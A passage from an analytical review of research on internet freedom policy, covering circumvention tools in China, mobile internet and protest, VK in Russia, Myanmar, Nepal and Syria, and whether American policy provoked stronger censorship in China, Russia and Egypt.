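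The information also spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. The students lived four to a room, so the 20 regular readers in the free-tool group would have at most 60 roommates, and about eight of them would learn of a given event this way. Students who have not heard the news do not know what to ask, and their roommates may think passing it on is riskier than reading it.

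Chen and Yang then simulated what would happen if every student had the tool. Free access alone would raise the share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers by three percentage points. Adding the encouragement would raise it by another 30 points, to 98 percent. The Panama Papers are a favourable example, because students learned and passed on news of them more readily than news of the other events in the quizzes. Chen and Yang also assumed that the government would not react, though they expect that access on that scale would bring a crackdown. They single out the State Department-funded Lantern Project as the kind of programme that supplies access passively and is likely to disappoint.

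### A sudden block and a pandemic

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram, reportedly to keep out pictures of the police using tear gas. In a 2018 study, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the block to see what people do when they suddenly lose something they enjoy. Among users who tagged their posts with a location in mainland China, the number posting each day fell by almost half. The other 53 percent carried on, which required a VPN or a similar tool. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate, very roughly, that 8 to 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram.

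A VPN that opens Instagram also opens other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from China rose by more than 600 percent on the day China blocked Instagram. The new users had not joined for politics, and almost 80 percent of the accounts they first followed were in entertainment, the arts or sport. By their second day, however, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A researcher on the study told the Open Technology Fund that conversation on Chinese Instagram itself had stayed unpolitical.

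Twitter sign-ups rose on the day of the block, not when the protests began, and they did not rise in Hong Kong, where Twitter was open. This suggests that the block, rather than the protests alone, drew people to Twitter. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, and some of it lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many of the people discussing his death had joined Twitter in the week after the block as in a normal week before it. About six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was roughly half as likely to take part as someone who had joined in a normal week. The block still cut many other people off from Instagram without any benefit to them.

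The early pandemic had a similar effect. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from mainland locations rose by 40 percent just after the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020, then settled about 10 percent above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still double a month later. By the end of the lockdown, citizen journalists and political bloggers had gained 3.6 times as many followers from China as they otherwise would have. A year later, nearly nine in ten new followers of these political and news accounts were still following them.

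People also looked up subjects other than the virus. Compared with the rest of Chinese-language Wikipedia, views of pages that China had once singled out for blocking rose by 15 percent, and views of pages about past Chinese leaders rose by 42 percent. On the Persian and Russian editions, which were open in Iran and Russia at the time, views of pages about past leaders fell relative to other pages. Chang and colleagues conclude that a crisis leads people to look up history when a censor has kept it from them. But pages about past leaders also gained 17 percent in Italian and 21 percent in German, which makes the contrast less sharp. The study did not measure opinion, and people who got past the firewall in 2020 could also read a great deal about how badly the United States and other democracies were doing.

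In these two cases, the interest came from a government's blunder and an epidemic, neither of which anyone abroad could have planned. Funders can still have tools ready with enough spare capacity for such moments. In defending its own spending, the Open Technology Fund argues that operators without support would have to limit use just when people most need the tools.

### Censorship by inconvenience

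Roberts offers an explanation for both the bored students and the determined Instagram users. In her book *Censored*, she treats most Chinese censorship as a tax on information rather than a ban. Blocked pages, slow connections and buried search results make information slower and harder to reach, which she calls "friction". Governments can also distract people by filling social media with other material, which she calls "flooding". She told the political scientist Henry Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that most internet users are impatient, so a small difference in convenience has a large effect on what they read. The Chinese government uses fear mainly against journalists and opinion leaders.

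On this view, leaks in the firewall are useful to the government. Researchers and businesses that badly need a foreign site can spend the time and money to reach it, which gives them less reason to complain, while most people do not bother. This offers the government a way out of the dictator's dilemma that Clinton described in 2011. It also explains why a free subscription changed so little in Beijing. The students no longer had to pay, but they still had to set the tool up, find something to read and believe it was worth their time, when an easier Chinese site was always available.

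Censorship that only makes information harder to reach fails when people notice it and badly want the information. In *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts argues that people get round censorship when they know about it, have a reason to look for information and have the means to reach it. The Instagram block made users aware of censorship and gave them a reason to get round it, and an app store gave them the means. China had been more gradual with Google, slowing it for several years before blocking it fully in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have been meant to wean users off Google, though they can only infer the motive.

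Roberts's account fits China in ordinary times better than it fits Russia's mobile allowlists or Iran's shutdowns, which are obvious to users. By her reasoning, such measures should drive people to look for ways around them, but an allowlist can leave people without any.

### Does entertainment keep people quiet?

People mostly use uncensored access for things that have little to do with politics, and some critics think this helps the government by making life under it more pleasant. The best-known evidence comes from East Germany. Morozov noted that East Germans with Western television were less politically active, and Chen and Yang cite a 2009 study by Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller, which found that East Germans who watched it became more supportive of their government.

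The Beijing experiment is a rough test of whether foreign entertainment calms people. Students who received the tool without encouragement used it for almost everything except news, so if entertainment had a calming effect, they should have ended up more content than the students who received nothing. They ended up slightly more critical of the government, though the difference could be due to chance. This does not refute the East German result, because students in Beijing already had Chinese video sites and social networks, and a VPN probably gave them less new entertainment than West German television gave East Germans. Foreign entertainment may still calm people where domestic media are dull.

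Advocates reply that people who use the tools for entertainment protect those who use them for politics. This applies Zuckerman's cute cat theory to the tools. Chen and Yang, for instance, presume that China tolerates many VPNs because businesses rely on them. Ordinary users also make a political user's connection less suspicious. A commenter on Zuckerman's 2010 post warned that an organiser who was the only person in an internet café using a VPN would be "doomed".

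This protection costs money because video uses far more bandwidth than text. An operator with a fixed budget could serve more people who read the news by blocking video, but it would lose the viewers whose traffic hides those readers. It would also lose anyone who might have come to watch a pop star and then read about Tiananmen.

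## What wider internet access and open platforms do to protest and repression

Connectivity and open platforms, the other two instruments of the internet freedom agenda, reach far more people than circumvention tools do, and researchers have studied their political effects on a much larger scale. Most of these studies look at commercial phone networks and social networks, so they test the theory that people who can get online and talk to each other will challenge their rulers more than they test the programs the US government funded.

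Arguments about this evidence often confuse three outcomes: more protest, a change of government, and lasting democracy. Russians protested in dozens of cities in December 2011, for example, but Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later. Most of the better studies measure protest or trust in government, so even a convincing result covers only part of the path from internet access to lasting democracy.

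*Facebook Causes Protests* (2019) gives two reasons why simple comparisons are misleading here. Places with good internet access tend to differ from other places in wealth and education, which also affect politics. People may also join a social network because they are already angry and organising, in which case the protest explains the network's growth. The better studies therefore rely on chance differences in timing or location, as the East German comparison did.

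### Mobile internet and trust in government

*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combines maps of 3G coverage with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first mobile technology that let people browse freely and share video from a phone. The study compares regions that got 3G at different times, controlling for permanent differences between regions and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

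Over the decade, 39 percent of the people in an average region gained 3G access. As a result, confidence in the national government fell 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 percent, and the share who thought the government was corrupt rose 1.4 points from 77 percent. In an average region of 1,000 people, that means 390 gained access and about 25 fewer trusted the government. Some of those 25 may never have owned a smartphone but heard the news from someone who did.

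Several checks suggest that 3G caused the fall in approval. In 452 regions, coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points within a year, and approval fell just after the jump but had not been falling before it. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet, did not reduce approval. Nor did 3G reduce confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. Lightning damages phone equipment and slows the building of networks, especially in poorer countries, so Guriev and colleagues also used it to predict which regions would get 3G late. The effect they found this way was about two and a half times as large as in an ordinary comparison of the same countries, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

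The effect of 3G on people's approval of their government depended most on censorship. Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but had no measurable effect on approval. Approval fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but did not censor the internet. People in censored countries may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government, which could hide part of a real fall. But the result fits the experiment in Beijing, where students' trust in the government fell clearly only when they had both uncensored access and a reason to read the news.

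Connectivity alone therefore does little to inform people whose government filters what they see. Circumvention tools could restore the effect, but only for their users. The average figures imply that going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowers confidence by about 6.4 points (2.5 divided by 0.39). If a tool restored the full effect for one person in 20, confidence across the country would fall by about 0.3 points.

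Lower trust is also not the same as democratic progress. Across eight countries with very little corruption, including Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government, perhaps because people saw how much worse things were elsewhere. In European elections, the spread of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Turnout fell by two points.

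Some of the distrust was well founded. Real corruption scandals, including those in the Panama Papers, raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. But Guriev and colleagues had no data to test how much false stories also contributed. They give examples of both possibilities, including a 2017 YouTube film about the wealth of Russia's prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, and false stories that spread on WhatsApp in support of Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil.

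### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Distrust may never lead to protest. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), who borrowed Diamond's phrase for the title of *Liberation Technology*, studied protest directly. They matched detailed maps of 2G coverage across Africa with the locations of protests reported in the news between 1998 and 2012. They compared changes in small areas within the same country and, like the 3G study after them, used lightning to find areas that got coverage late for reasons unrelated to politics.

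Phone coverage increased protest when the economy was doing badly but made no difference in good times. When economic growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percentage points more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on which record of protests the researchers used. For example, if such a downturn raised protests by 10 percent in an area without coverage, it would raise them by 18 to 33 percent in an area with full coverage.

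Because news agencies may hear about more protests in places with phones, Manacorda and Tesei also used surveys that asked Africans whether they had protested, and found much the same pattern. From these surveys they estimated that about half the effect came from people learning more and half from people finding it easier to act together. The effect was larger in cities, in non-democratic countries and where the state controlled the media.

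2G therefore helped people protest without making the public as a whole less happy with its rulers. Guriev and colleagues explain that a motivated minority can organise a march by text message, while most people do not seek out political information and change their minds only when it reaches them easily. Paying for phone masts does not create the grievances that lead people to protest.

### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

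Text messages travel between people who already have each other's numbers, whereas a social network can bring strangers together. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, tested whether this matters by studying how wider use of VKontakte, the most popular social network in Russia, affected a city's likelihood of protest. On the weekend of 10–11 December 2011, people in about 13 percent of the 625 cities in the study protested against fraud in that month's parliamentary election.

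Researchers used chance differences in how early the social network VK reached different cities. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and at first approved each account himself. Most early users were his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives in their home towns. Cities that happened to send several students to the university in Durov's years therefore got a head start on VK over cities that sent them a few years earlier or later but were probably similar in other ways.

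Cities that had sent 10 percent more students in Durov's years had about 1.3 percent more VK users in 2011, and their chance of a protest was about 0.6 percentage points higher. If the students affected protest only through VK, one percent more VK users would raise the chance of a protest by about 0.46 points (0.6 divided by 1.3), and 10 percent more would raise it by 4.6 points. By the same method, 10 percent more users would increase the number of protesters by 19 percent.

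These estimates are imprecise, and the researchers consider anything from about 2 to 18 points compatible with their data. But VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of the late 1990s or in 2005, which suggests that cities with more VK users had not simply always been more prone to protest.

VK also increased support for the government, raising the vote for Medvedev in 2008, Putin in 2012 and the ruling party in 2011 and 2016. In a large survey just before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were more likely to give the government the highest rating and less likely to say they might protest. Political posts on VK were on average neutral or favourable to the government. VK apparently made most people slightly more content while making it easier for the discontented minority to act.

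Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK worked mainly by helping people coordinate. Activists set up VK groups for almost every city with a protest, and VK's effect was larger in big cities, where organising is harder. Among cities with the same total number of users, those where people were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests, although users of both networks were discussing the fraud. News of the fraud may have turned people against the government in the few days after the survey. The researchers think this can't be the whole explanation, since protesters made broader complaints and VK was still helping the ruling party in 2016.

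Some funders had hoped to help small groups organise in secret, but the Russian protesters used a large commercial network that the authorities could read. If coordination depends on everyone using the same platform, a safer one that only activists use may be a poor substitute for a popular one.

#### A correction

In 2023 the researchers published an *Online Corrigendum* to the study because they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two of their control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, 10 percent more students in Durov's years predicted only about 0.3 percent more VK users, a link too weak to distinguish from chance. The link between students and protest remained about the same. Dividing the protest figure by the VK figure (0.6 by 0.3) gives an implausibly large effect of VK, and the estimate is so uncertain that almost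 any effect would be consistent with the data.

Enikolopov and colleagues regard this as a technical problem. The two corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the original result returns if the calculation includes only one of them. It also returns with driving distances, which they prefer because they believe students travelled by road. They also show that adding random noise to one distance restores the result.

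The noise test is weak evidence because adding noise also destroys any real information in the distance measure, and the corrected figures suggest there was some. Among cities at a given distance from Moscow, those closer to Saint Petersburg had clearly more VK users, so part of the apparent effect of Durov's classmates may have been due to geography. The driving-distance result counts against this, since the link remains strong after allowing for much the same geography, but the researchers chose that measure after the original one had failed. The study is still reasonable evidence that VK helped people protest, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much.

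In a later summary, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), the three researchers warn that their result may not apply elsewhere, because the protests surprised the Russian government. A government that expects such protests can censor posts that call for collective action or fill the network with posts of its own.

### Myanmar

Easier coordination also helps people who want to attack a minority, and Myanmar is the best-known example. A SIM card there could cost hundreds of dollars until foreign phone companies entered the market in 2014. The price then fell to about $1.50, and millions of people went online within a few years, most of them through Facebook. The internet freedom agenda had hoped for this kind of rapid connection to an open, lightly regulated platform.

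Buddhist nationalists and Myanmar's armed forces used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. *The New York Times* reported that hundreds of military personnel had run false accounts and pages, some disguised as fan pages for pop stars. Facebook had very few staff who could read Burmese, and it admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

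It is hard to know how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Still, the case shows a risk that advocates of open platforms seldom considered. They expected states to try to silence speech, so they tried to keep platforms open, but in Myanmar soldiers wanted the platform open because they were using it.

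Myanmar's army turned against Facebook when its opponents needed the site more than the army did. After the army seized power in February 2021, people used Facebook to organise strikes and marches, and within days the army ordered internet providers to block it. The protests continued for weeks, soldiers shot hundreds of demonstrators, and the country fell into civil war, with the army still holding the capital.

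### Nepal

Nepal's government tried to block social media platforms in peacetime and fell within a week. On 4 September 2025 it ordered internet providers to block 26 services, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because the companies had not registered under new rules. Young Nepalis had been using social media to mock the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On 8 September they marched in Kathmandu and other cities, and the police killed 19 people. The government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

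The ban explains only part of the government's fall. The marchers' complaints about corruption and unemployment were much older, and many more people came out after the police had killed protesters. The ban seems to have given people with scattered grievances a common cause and a date to protest. The reaction fits both Zuckerman's cute cat theory and Roberts's account of resistance to censorship, since Nepalis use these services for business and to call the many relatives who work abroad.

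Thousands of people then debated who should lead Nepal on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, and favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on 12 September after talks that involved the president and the army, and an election was called for March 2026. But Nepal already had competitive elections and a fairly free press, and its government had less to lose by giving up power than the governments that the internet freedom agenda was mainly aimed at.

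### Which governments expand access, and for whom

In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann (2015) found that among authoritarian countries between 1993 and 2010, the governments that censored the press most were more likely to introduce and expand the internet. They treated press censorship as a sign of how much a government worried about public opinion. If the internet endangered dictators, the most worried governments should have held it back.

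Rød and Weidmann infer that these governments expected to control the internet and benefit from it. State-run telephone companies often provide the connections, so officials can filter what people read and see who is writing. But the governments may instead have wanted the internet for trade and felt confident that they could handle the political risk. Either explanation counts against the dictator's dilemma that Clinton described, since the governments with the most to lose from free speech were not choosing between control and internet access.

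Governments also influence who gets connected. In a 2016 study in *Science*, Weidmann and four colleagues used internet traffic records to estimate how many people were online in the home regions of different ethnic groups. Groups shut out of political power had much less access than groups in power, and differences in wealth and geography did not explain the gap. A country's average level of access can therefore rise while the people with the strongest reasons to oppose the government remain offline. This is a particular problem for programmes that expand access through the national government or its telephone company.

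### Access and violence in Syria

Internet access can expose people living under a violent government to a different kind of danger. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes studied killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. She used software to sort written records of deaths into targeted killings, in which the victim was singled out, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. She compared these with the level of internet access in different parts of the country.

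A larger share of the government's violence was targeted where the internet was more accessible, and the government killed more indiscriminately where it restricted access. Gohdes argues that the government faced a trade-off. Leaving the internet on let it watch its opponents and find particular people, especially in areas it did not fully control. Cutting access made it harder for the opposition to organise but left the government with less idea of whom to look for.

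The pattern does not prove that access determined the method of killing, because a commander who planned to bombard a town might have cut its internet first. But Gohdes's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the value of connectivity depends on protection from surveillance. An activist who has a phone but no secure way to use it may be easier to find than one without a phone. Secure messaging, which gets less attention than circumvention, could therefore matter more to that activist than access to foreign news.

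These findings also complicate the case for always keeping people connected. Evidence from Syria suggests that the surveillance Morozov warned about can endanger people well before a protest ends. Yet people who lost access in Syria were not safer, as they faced more indiscriminate violence.

### Did governments catch up?

The studies of Africa and Russia cover protests up to 2012, when many governments had little experience with mobile phones or social networks. Later research suggests that the advantage to protesters may have shrunk. *Modelling temporal dynamics* (2023) compares internet use with the number of anti-government protests in 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. In non-democracies, growing internet use was associated with more protests until 2010. After 2010 it made no difference, though growth in mobile subscriptions still slightly increased protests. In established democracies,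 growing internet use did not increase protests even before 2010.

Other comparisons across countries disagree. Ruijgrok (2017), in *From the Web to the Streets*, found that internet use increased protest under authoritarian governments between 1990 and 2013. Weidmann and Rød (2019), in *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies*, found fewer protests in autocracies' better-connected cities between 2005 and 2012. They disagree partly because they measured internet access differently. Ruijgrok used the share of a country's population that was online, while Weidmann and Rød used traffic from individual cities, which reflects equipment more than users. A country could have more protests as the internet spread even if its best-connected cities, where the police were also strongest, had fewer.

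*Modelling temporal dynamics* attributes the change after 2010 to governments that learned to censor and monitor the internet. Its main example is Russia, where the state left the internet fairly free until the protests of 2011–12 and then began to control it much more aggressively. The timing alone can't prove this explanation, because the people most likely to protest may already have been online by 2010, in which case connecting the rest would have added few protesters. The study also relies on news reports of protests, and it has no source of chance variation, like Durov's classmates or lightning, to separate the effect of the internet from other changes.

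Guriev and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of 3G on trust was fairly stable from 2008 to 2017. The two results are compatible, because governments may have become better at stopping unhappy people from acting together without becoming better at keeping them happy. If so, judging wider access by its effect on opinion would overstate how much it helps democratic movements.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and three colleagues reviewed 496 articles on digital media and democracy for the broadest survey of the research, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Digital media were often associated with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies. They were also associated with falling trust, populism and polarisation, especially in established democracies. The first finding is encouraging for the internet freedom agenda,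 which mainly targeted autocracies. But *Modelling temporal dynamics* notes that only two of the 496 articles used methods suited to showing that digital media caused protest. The number of weaker studies can't make up for that, since many of them share the same faults.

### From protest to democracy

The evidence becomes much thinner after the protest itself. Well-known cases ended very differently:

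| | Did the protests bring down the government? | What happened to democracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 2010–11 | Yes | Elected governments for about a decade, until the president suspended parliament in 2021 |
| Egypt, 2011 | Yes | An elected president in 2012, whom the army removed in 2013 |
| Russia, 2011–12 | No | Putin returned to the presidency and repression increased |
| Myanmar, 2021 | No | Military rule and civil war |
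| Nepal, 2025 | Yes | An interim government in a country that was already an electoral democracy |

These cases are famous because so many people protested, so they can't show how often wider access leads to any of these results. Tunisia does suggest how much video can add. A street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in December 2010, and a smartphone recording of the protest that followed spread across the country. Another vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had done the same a few months earlier, with no political consequences. Guriev and colleagues repeat the suggestion that this was because nobody filmed it. But video isn't enough to produce a constitution or keep an army out of politics, and Tunisia's later history depended on parties, unions and courts.

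Rød and Weidmann's study is one of the few to look for an effect on democracy itself, and it found none. Between 2006 and 2010, moves towards democracy were more common in autocracies with low internet use. Six countries with high internet use became more autocratic, and none with low use did. But these numbers are small, the period ended just as the Arab uprisings began, and most people in nearly all autocracies were still offline. The study is therefore better evidence against a large, quick effect than against the slow growth of a public sphere that Shirky had in mind.

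One reason protest may not lead to democracy is that the internet makes it too easy to gather a crowd. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has argued that older movements spent years building organisations before they could fill a square, and that these organisations later helped them negotiate and survive setbacks. A movement that fills the square in a week may have nobody who can make decisions for it. This would explain why Egypt's protesters removed a president but then lost out to the army and the Muslim Brotherhood, which had both been organised for decades.

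People who can already vote a government out depend less on a protest movement. Guriev and colleagues cite research by Luke Miner that credits faster internet in Malaysia with helping to end the ruling coalition's 40-year monopoly on power. In 2008 the coalition lost the two-thirds majority that had let it change the constitution, and in 2018 it lost office. Malaysia had a relatively free internet, and although its elections were unfair, votes were still counted.

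## Whether the agenda provoked stronger censorship

Governments responded to circumvention tools and online protest with new methods of censorship, surveillance and control. Some critics of the internet freedom agenda suspect that American policy provoked some of this. If so, the policy made the government's response, the sixth step of the causal chain, harder on the people it was meant to help. This is difficult to test because governments had several reasons to tighten control in the same years.

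### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that governments would have built the controls anyway. A state that already supervised newspapers and television was unlikely to leave the internet alone once most of its citizens used it, and filtering equipment kept improving. If so, controls should have appeared before the American programmes and in countries Washington never targeted, and they should cover gambling and fraud as well as politics.

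Protests, rather than the agenda, may have driven governments to strengthen censorship. Officials who see a crowd gather through Facebook, at home or in a neighbouring country, have a new reason to control Facebook. If this explanation is right, new controls would come soon after protests and target the tools protesters used, regardless of who funded them.

According to the sponsorship explanation, American involvement itself provoked stronger censorship, because a circumvention tool looks more threatening when a foreign secretary of state announces grants for it. If so, governments would tighten controls after American speeches and grants, even when nobody was protesting. Censors would also pursue American-funded tools harder than commercial tools with as many users, and ease off when the funding stopped.

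The timing of new censorship rarely shows whether a government was reacting to protests or to American sponsorship, because American attention also followed protests. Clinton gave her first speech on internet freedom seven months after the Iranian protests of 2009 and her second four days after Egypt's president resigned. Official statements are also poor evidence of motive, since a government benefits from blaming Washington whatever its real reasons. Internal documents would be better evidence, but they seldom become public.

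Sponsorship may also have hastened controls that governments would have imposed anyway. If a government would have built a filter in 2014 but built it in 2012 because of American grants, the policy is responsible for two years of filtering.

| | American policy | Protest or war | China's controls | Russia's controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | Trade doctrine of an unregulated internet | | State gateways for all foreign traffic (1996) | Security services gain access to providers' traffic |
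| 2009 | Request to Twitter over Iran (June) | Iran (June), Xinjiang (July) | Blocks on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook | No national blacklist |
| 2010 | Clinton's first speech (January) | | White paper on the internet (June) | Child-protection law (December) |
| 2011 | Clinton's second speech (February) | Arab uprisings, Russia (December) | New national internet office (May) | No national blacklist |
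| 2012 | Grants continue | Russia | Detection of Tor bridges | Blacklist law (July) |
| 2014 | Grants continue | Kyiv, Hong Kong | Block on Instagram (September) | Blocks on opposition sites (March) |
| 2019 | Grants continue | | | Sovereign internet law (May) |
| 2025–26 | Aid cuts (early 2025) | War in Ukraine | | Allowlist, wider shutdown powers |

### China

China had the main parts of its censorship system before Clinton spoke. In February 1996 the State Council ordered that all international traffic pass through approved gateways, which gave the government a few places to install filters. In 2009 China blocked the three American platforms that Washington most admired, and after deadly riots in Xinjiang that July it cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. It blocked Twitter on 2 June, two days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown and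 about two weeks before the State Department's request to the company over Iran, so the request can't have caused the block.

Clinton's speech did provoke an angry reply. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Ma Zhaoxu, said that American criticism was contrary to the facts and harmful to relations. Two days later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, accused the United States of using YouTube and Twitter to stir up the unrest in Iran. In June 2010 the government's white paper *The Internet in China* declared that "the Internet sovereignty of China should be respected and protected". The government also promised to bring 45 percent of the population online within five years, so it wanted wider access as well as control, like the heavy censors in Rød and Weidmann's study.

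The timing makes it plausible that the speech influenced the white paper, but the doctrine in the white paper was older. In June 2009, China, Russia and four Central Asian states had signed an agreement that listed information harmful to their political systems among the threats to their security. The American campaign gave China a reason to state its doctrine more forcefully, and perhaps sooner, but there is little sign that China developed the doctrine in response.

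American funding more plausibly explains the blocking of particular tools. The American government paid for much of Tor's development, and China would have had no reason to develop probes for Tor bridges if Tor had not existed. But China also went after Shadowsocks, which a Chinese programmer had written without American money. The programmer took the code down in 2015 after a visit from the police. Censors seem to have cared more about whether a tool worked than about who had paid for it.

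Chinese officials also censor more than the national government requires. CEPA's *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship* describes May 2025 research that found some provincial governments blocked ten times as many websites as the national firewall. Provincial officials censor to hide local scandals and protect their careers, and American policy doesn't explain why one province filters so much more than another.

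### Russia

Russia is better evidence for the protest explanation, because it left the internet mostly open in the two years Clinton's campaign had the most publicity. Its security services could already monitor traffic, and courts could ban individual pages as extremist, but there was no national blacklist. Russia tightened its controls after the protests over the December 2011 parliamentary election.

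President Putin signed the blacklist law in July 2012, less than eight months after the protests began. It let officials order providers to block pages without going to court if the pages contained child abuse images, drug instructions or encouragement of suicide. A second law, signed in December 2013 during the uprising in Kyiv, extended this power to calls for unauthorised protests. In March 2014 the authorities used it to block three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny.

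The blacklist law amended a child-protection law that parliament had passed in December 2010, before the protests. Some kind of blacklist might have followed even without the protests, though its rapid extension to politics would then be harder to explain.

Putin blamed the Americans for the protests. On 8 December 2011 he said that Clinton, who had criticised the election, had given a "signal" to opposition activists, who then went to work with State Department support. If he believed this, he saw the protests as American-sponsored and would not have treated protest and sponsorship as separate reasons for the crackdown. But his complaint was about American criticism of the election and money for Russian organisations. The protesters had mostly organised on VK, which they could reach without circumvention tools. The crackdown is therefore much easier to connect to American democracy promotion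 in general than to the internet freedom agenda.

In April 2014 Putin told a media forum that the internet had begun as a CIA project and was still developing as one. Critics sometimes quote this as proof that the internet freedom agenda backfired. But he was speaking ten months after Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies collected, and a month after Russia annexed Crimea. Snowden's documents gave Russia a more concrete reason to distrust American internet companies than any speech about the freedom to connect.

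The sovereign internet law of May 2019 had military and practical motives too. Its sponsors justified it by pointing to the "aggressive nature" of the American cyber strategy published the previous September, and the failed attempt to block Telegram in 2018 had shown that Russia's existing methods were crude. The law required providers to install filtering equipment that the state controls centrally. *TSPU: Russia's Decentralized Censorship System*, a 2022 study by Diwen Xue and colleagues, found more than a million internet addresses behind such equipment, spread over 650 networks. About 70 percent of these addresses were no more than two network steps from the equipment, so it can often filter traffic between Russians as well as traffic from abroad.

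The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the government a stronger reason to use the system. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) cites two sets of measurements showing that Russian censorship spread to more sites and services during the war. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) reports that by 2025 the authorities were cutting mobile internet over alleged drone threats and around major political events.

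*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) describes further controls in Russia. Rules from November 2025 named "external information influences" as a threat to the Russian internet and let the regulator censor in response. A February 2026 law lets the Federal Security Service shut down networks once the president issues a decree. Officials said mobile restrictions in parts of Ulyanovsk region would last until the war ended. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly told providers to bar VPN users, and researchers found many mainstream Russian services checking their users for signs of a VPN.

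The phrase about external influences fits the sponsorship explanation, but a government at war has other foreign information to worry about, and it may also restrict mobile networks because drones can use them to navigate. Russia's harshest measures also came long after the agenda's most public years. By then, the US government was funding tools but no longer making speeches about a dictator's dilemma.

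### Egypt's shutdown

Governments may have invested in more selective controls partly because a complete shutdown can backfire. The best-known evidence of this is the political scientist Navid Hassanpour's work on Egypt. Egypt had done little filtering before 2011, so it had few options between watching the protesters and disconnecting the country.

*Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) compares the first day of protest in Cairo, 25 January, with 28 January, when the government cut off internet and mobile phone service. Until then the protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square. On the 28th they spread across the city, and by six in the evening they had overwhelmed the police and the government had called in the army. An earlier version of the study, which Slee (2011) examined, counted eight protests in different parts of Cairo that day. Hassanpour suggested that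 the shutdown angered people who had taken no interest in politics, forced them to talk face to face, and spread out a protest that social media had concentrated in one square.

His model shows why less communication could produce more protest. In it, each person joins once enough of the people they hear from have joined. Suppose a woman will march when at least half the people she hears from are marching. Online she hears from ten people, two of whom are marching, so she stays at home. After the shutdown she hears from only three neighbours, two of whom are those same marchers, so she joins them. If the two marchers had lived across the city, the shutdown would have cut her off from them and she would have had even less reason to go out. The model explains how a shutdown can spread protest but does not imply that it usually will.

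Nobody can separate the shutdown's effect from other causes with only one city and one shutdown to study. Activists had called for mass protests after midday prayers on Friday 28 January before the shutdown began. Prayers brought people together at mosques all over Cairo, which could have produced scattered marches even without a shutdown. The Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's largest opposition organisation, had also decided to take part. Hassanpour's survey of earlier revolutions did not persuade Slee either, though he thought the study was better than competing anecdotes because it made a specific claim and gave a mechanism for it.

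Gerbaudo (2013), in *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'*, also argues that the blackout had mobilising side effects, and Keating, in *How censorship can backfire*, adds that the largest demonstrations of Iran's 1979 revolution took place during an information blackout. But Little (2015), in *Communication Technology and Protest*, uses a formal model to reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that cutting communication should usually reduce protest. In the model, better communication generally increases protest because it helps people coordinate tactics, such as where and when to meet, while better information about politics can either encourage or discourage them.

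A shutdown can drive people into the streets, but the outcome also depends on whether security forces are willing to shoot them. Egypt's army stayed largely neutral. In Iran in January 2026, according to Vesteinsson, the government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days while its forces killed thousands of people.

### How control methods spread

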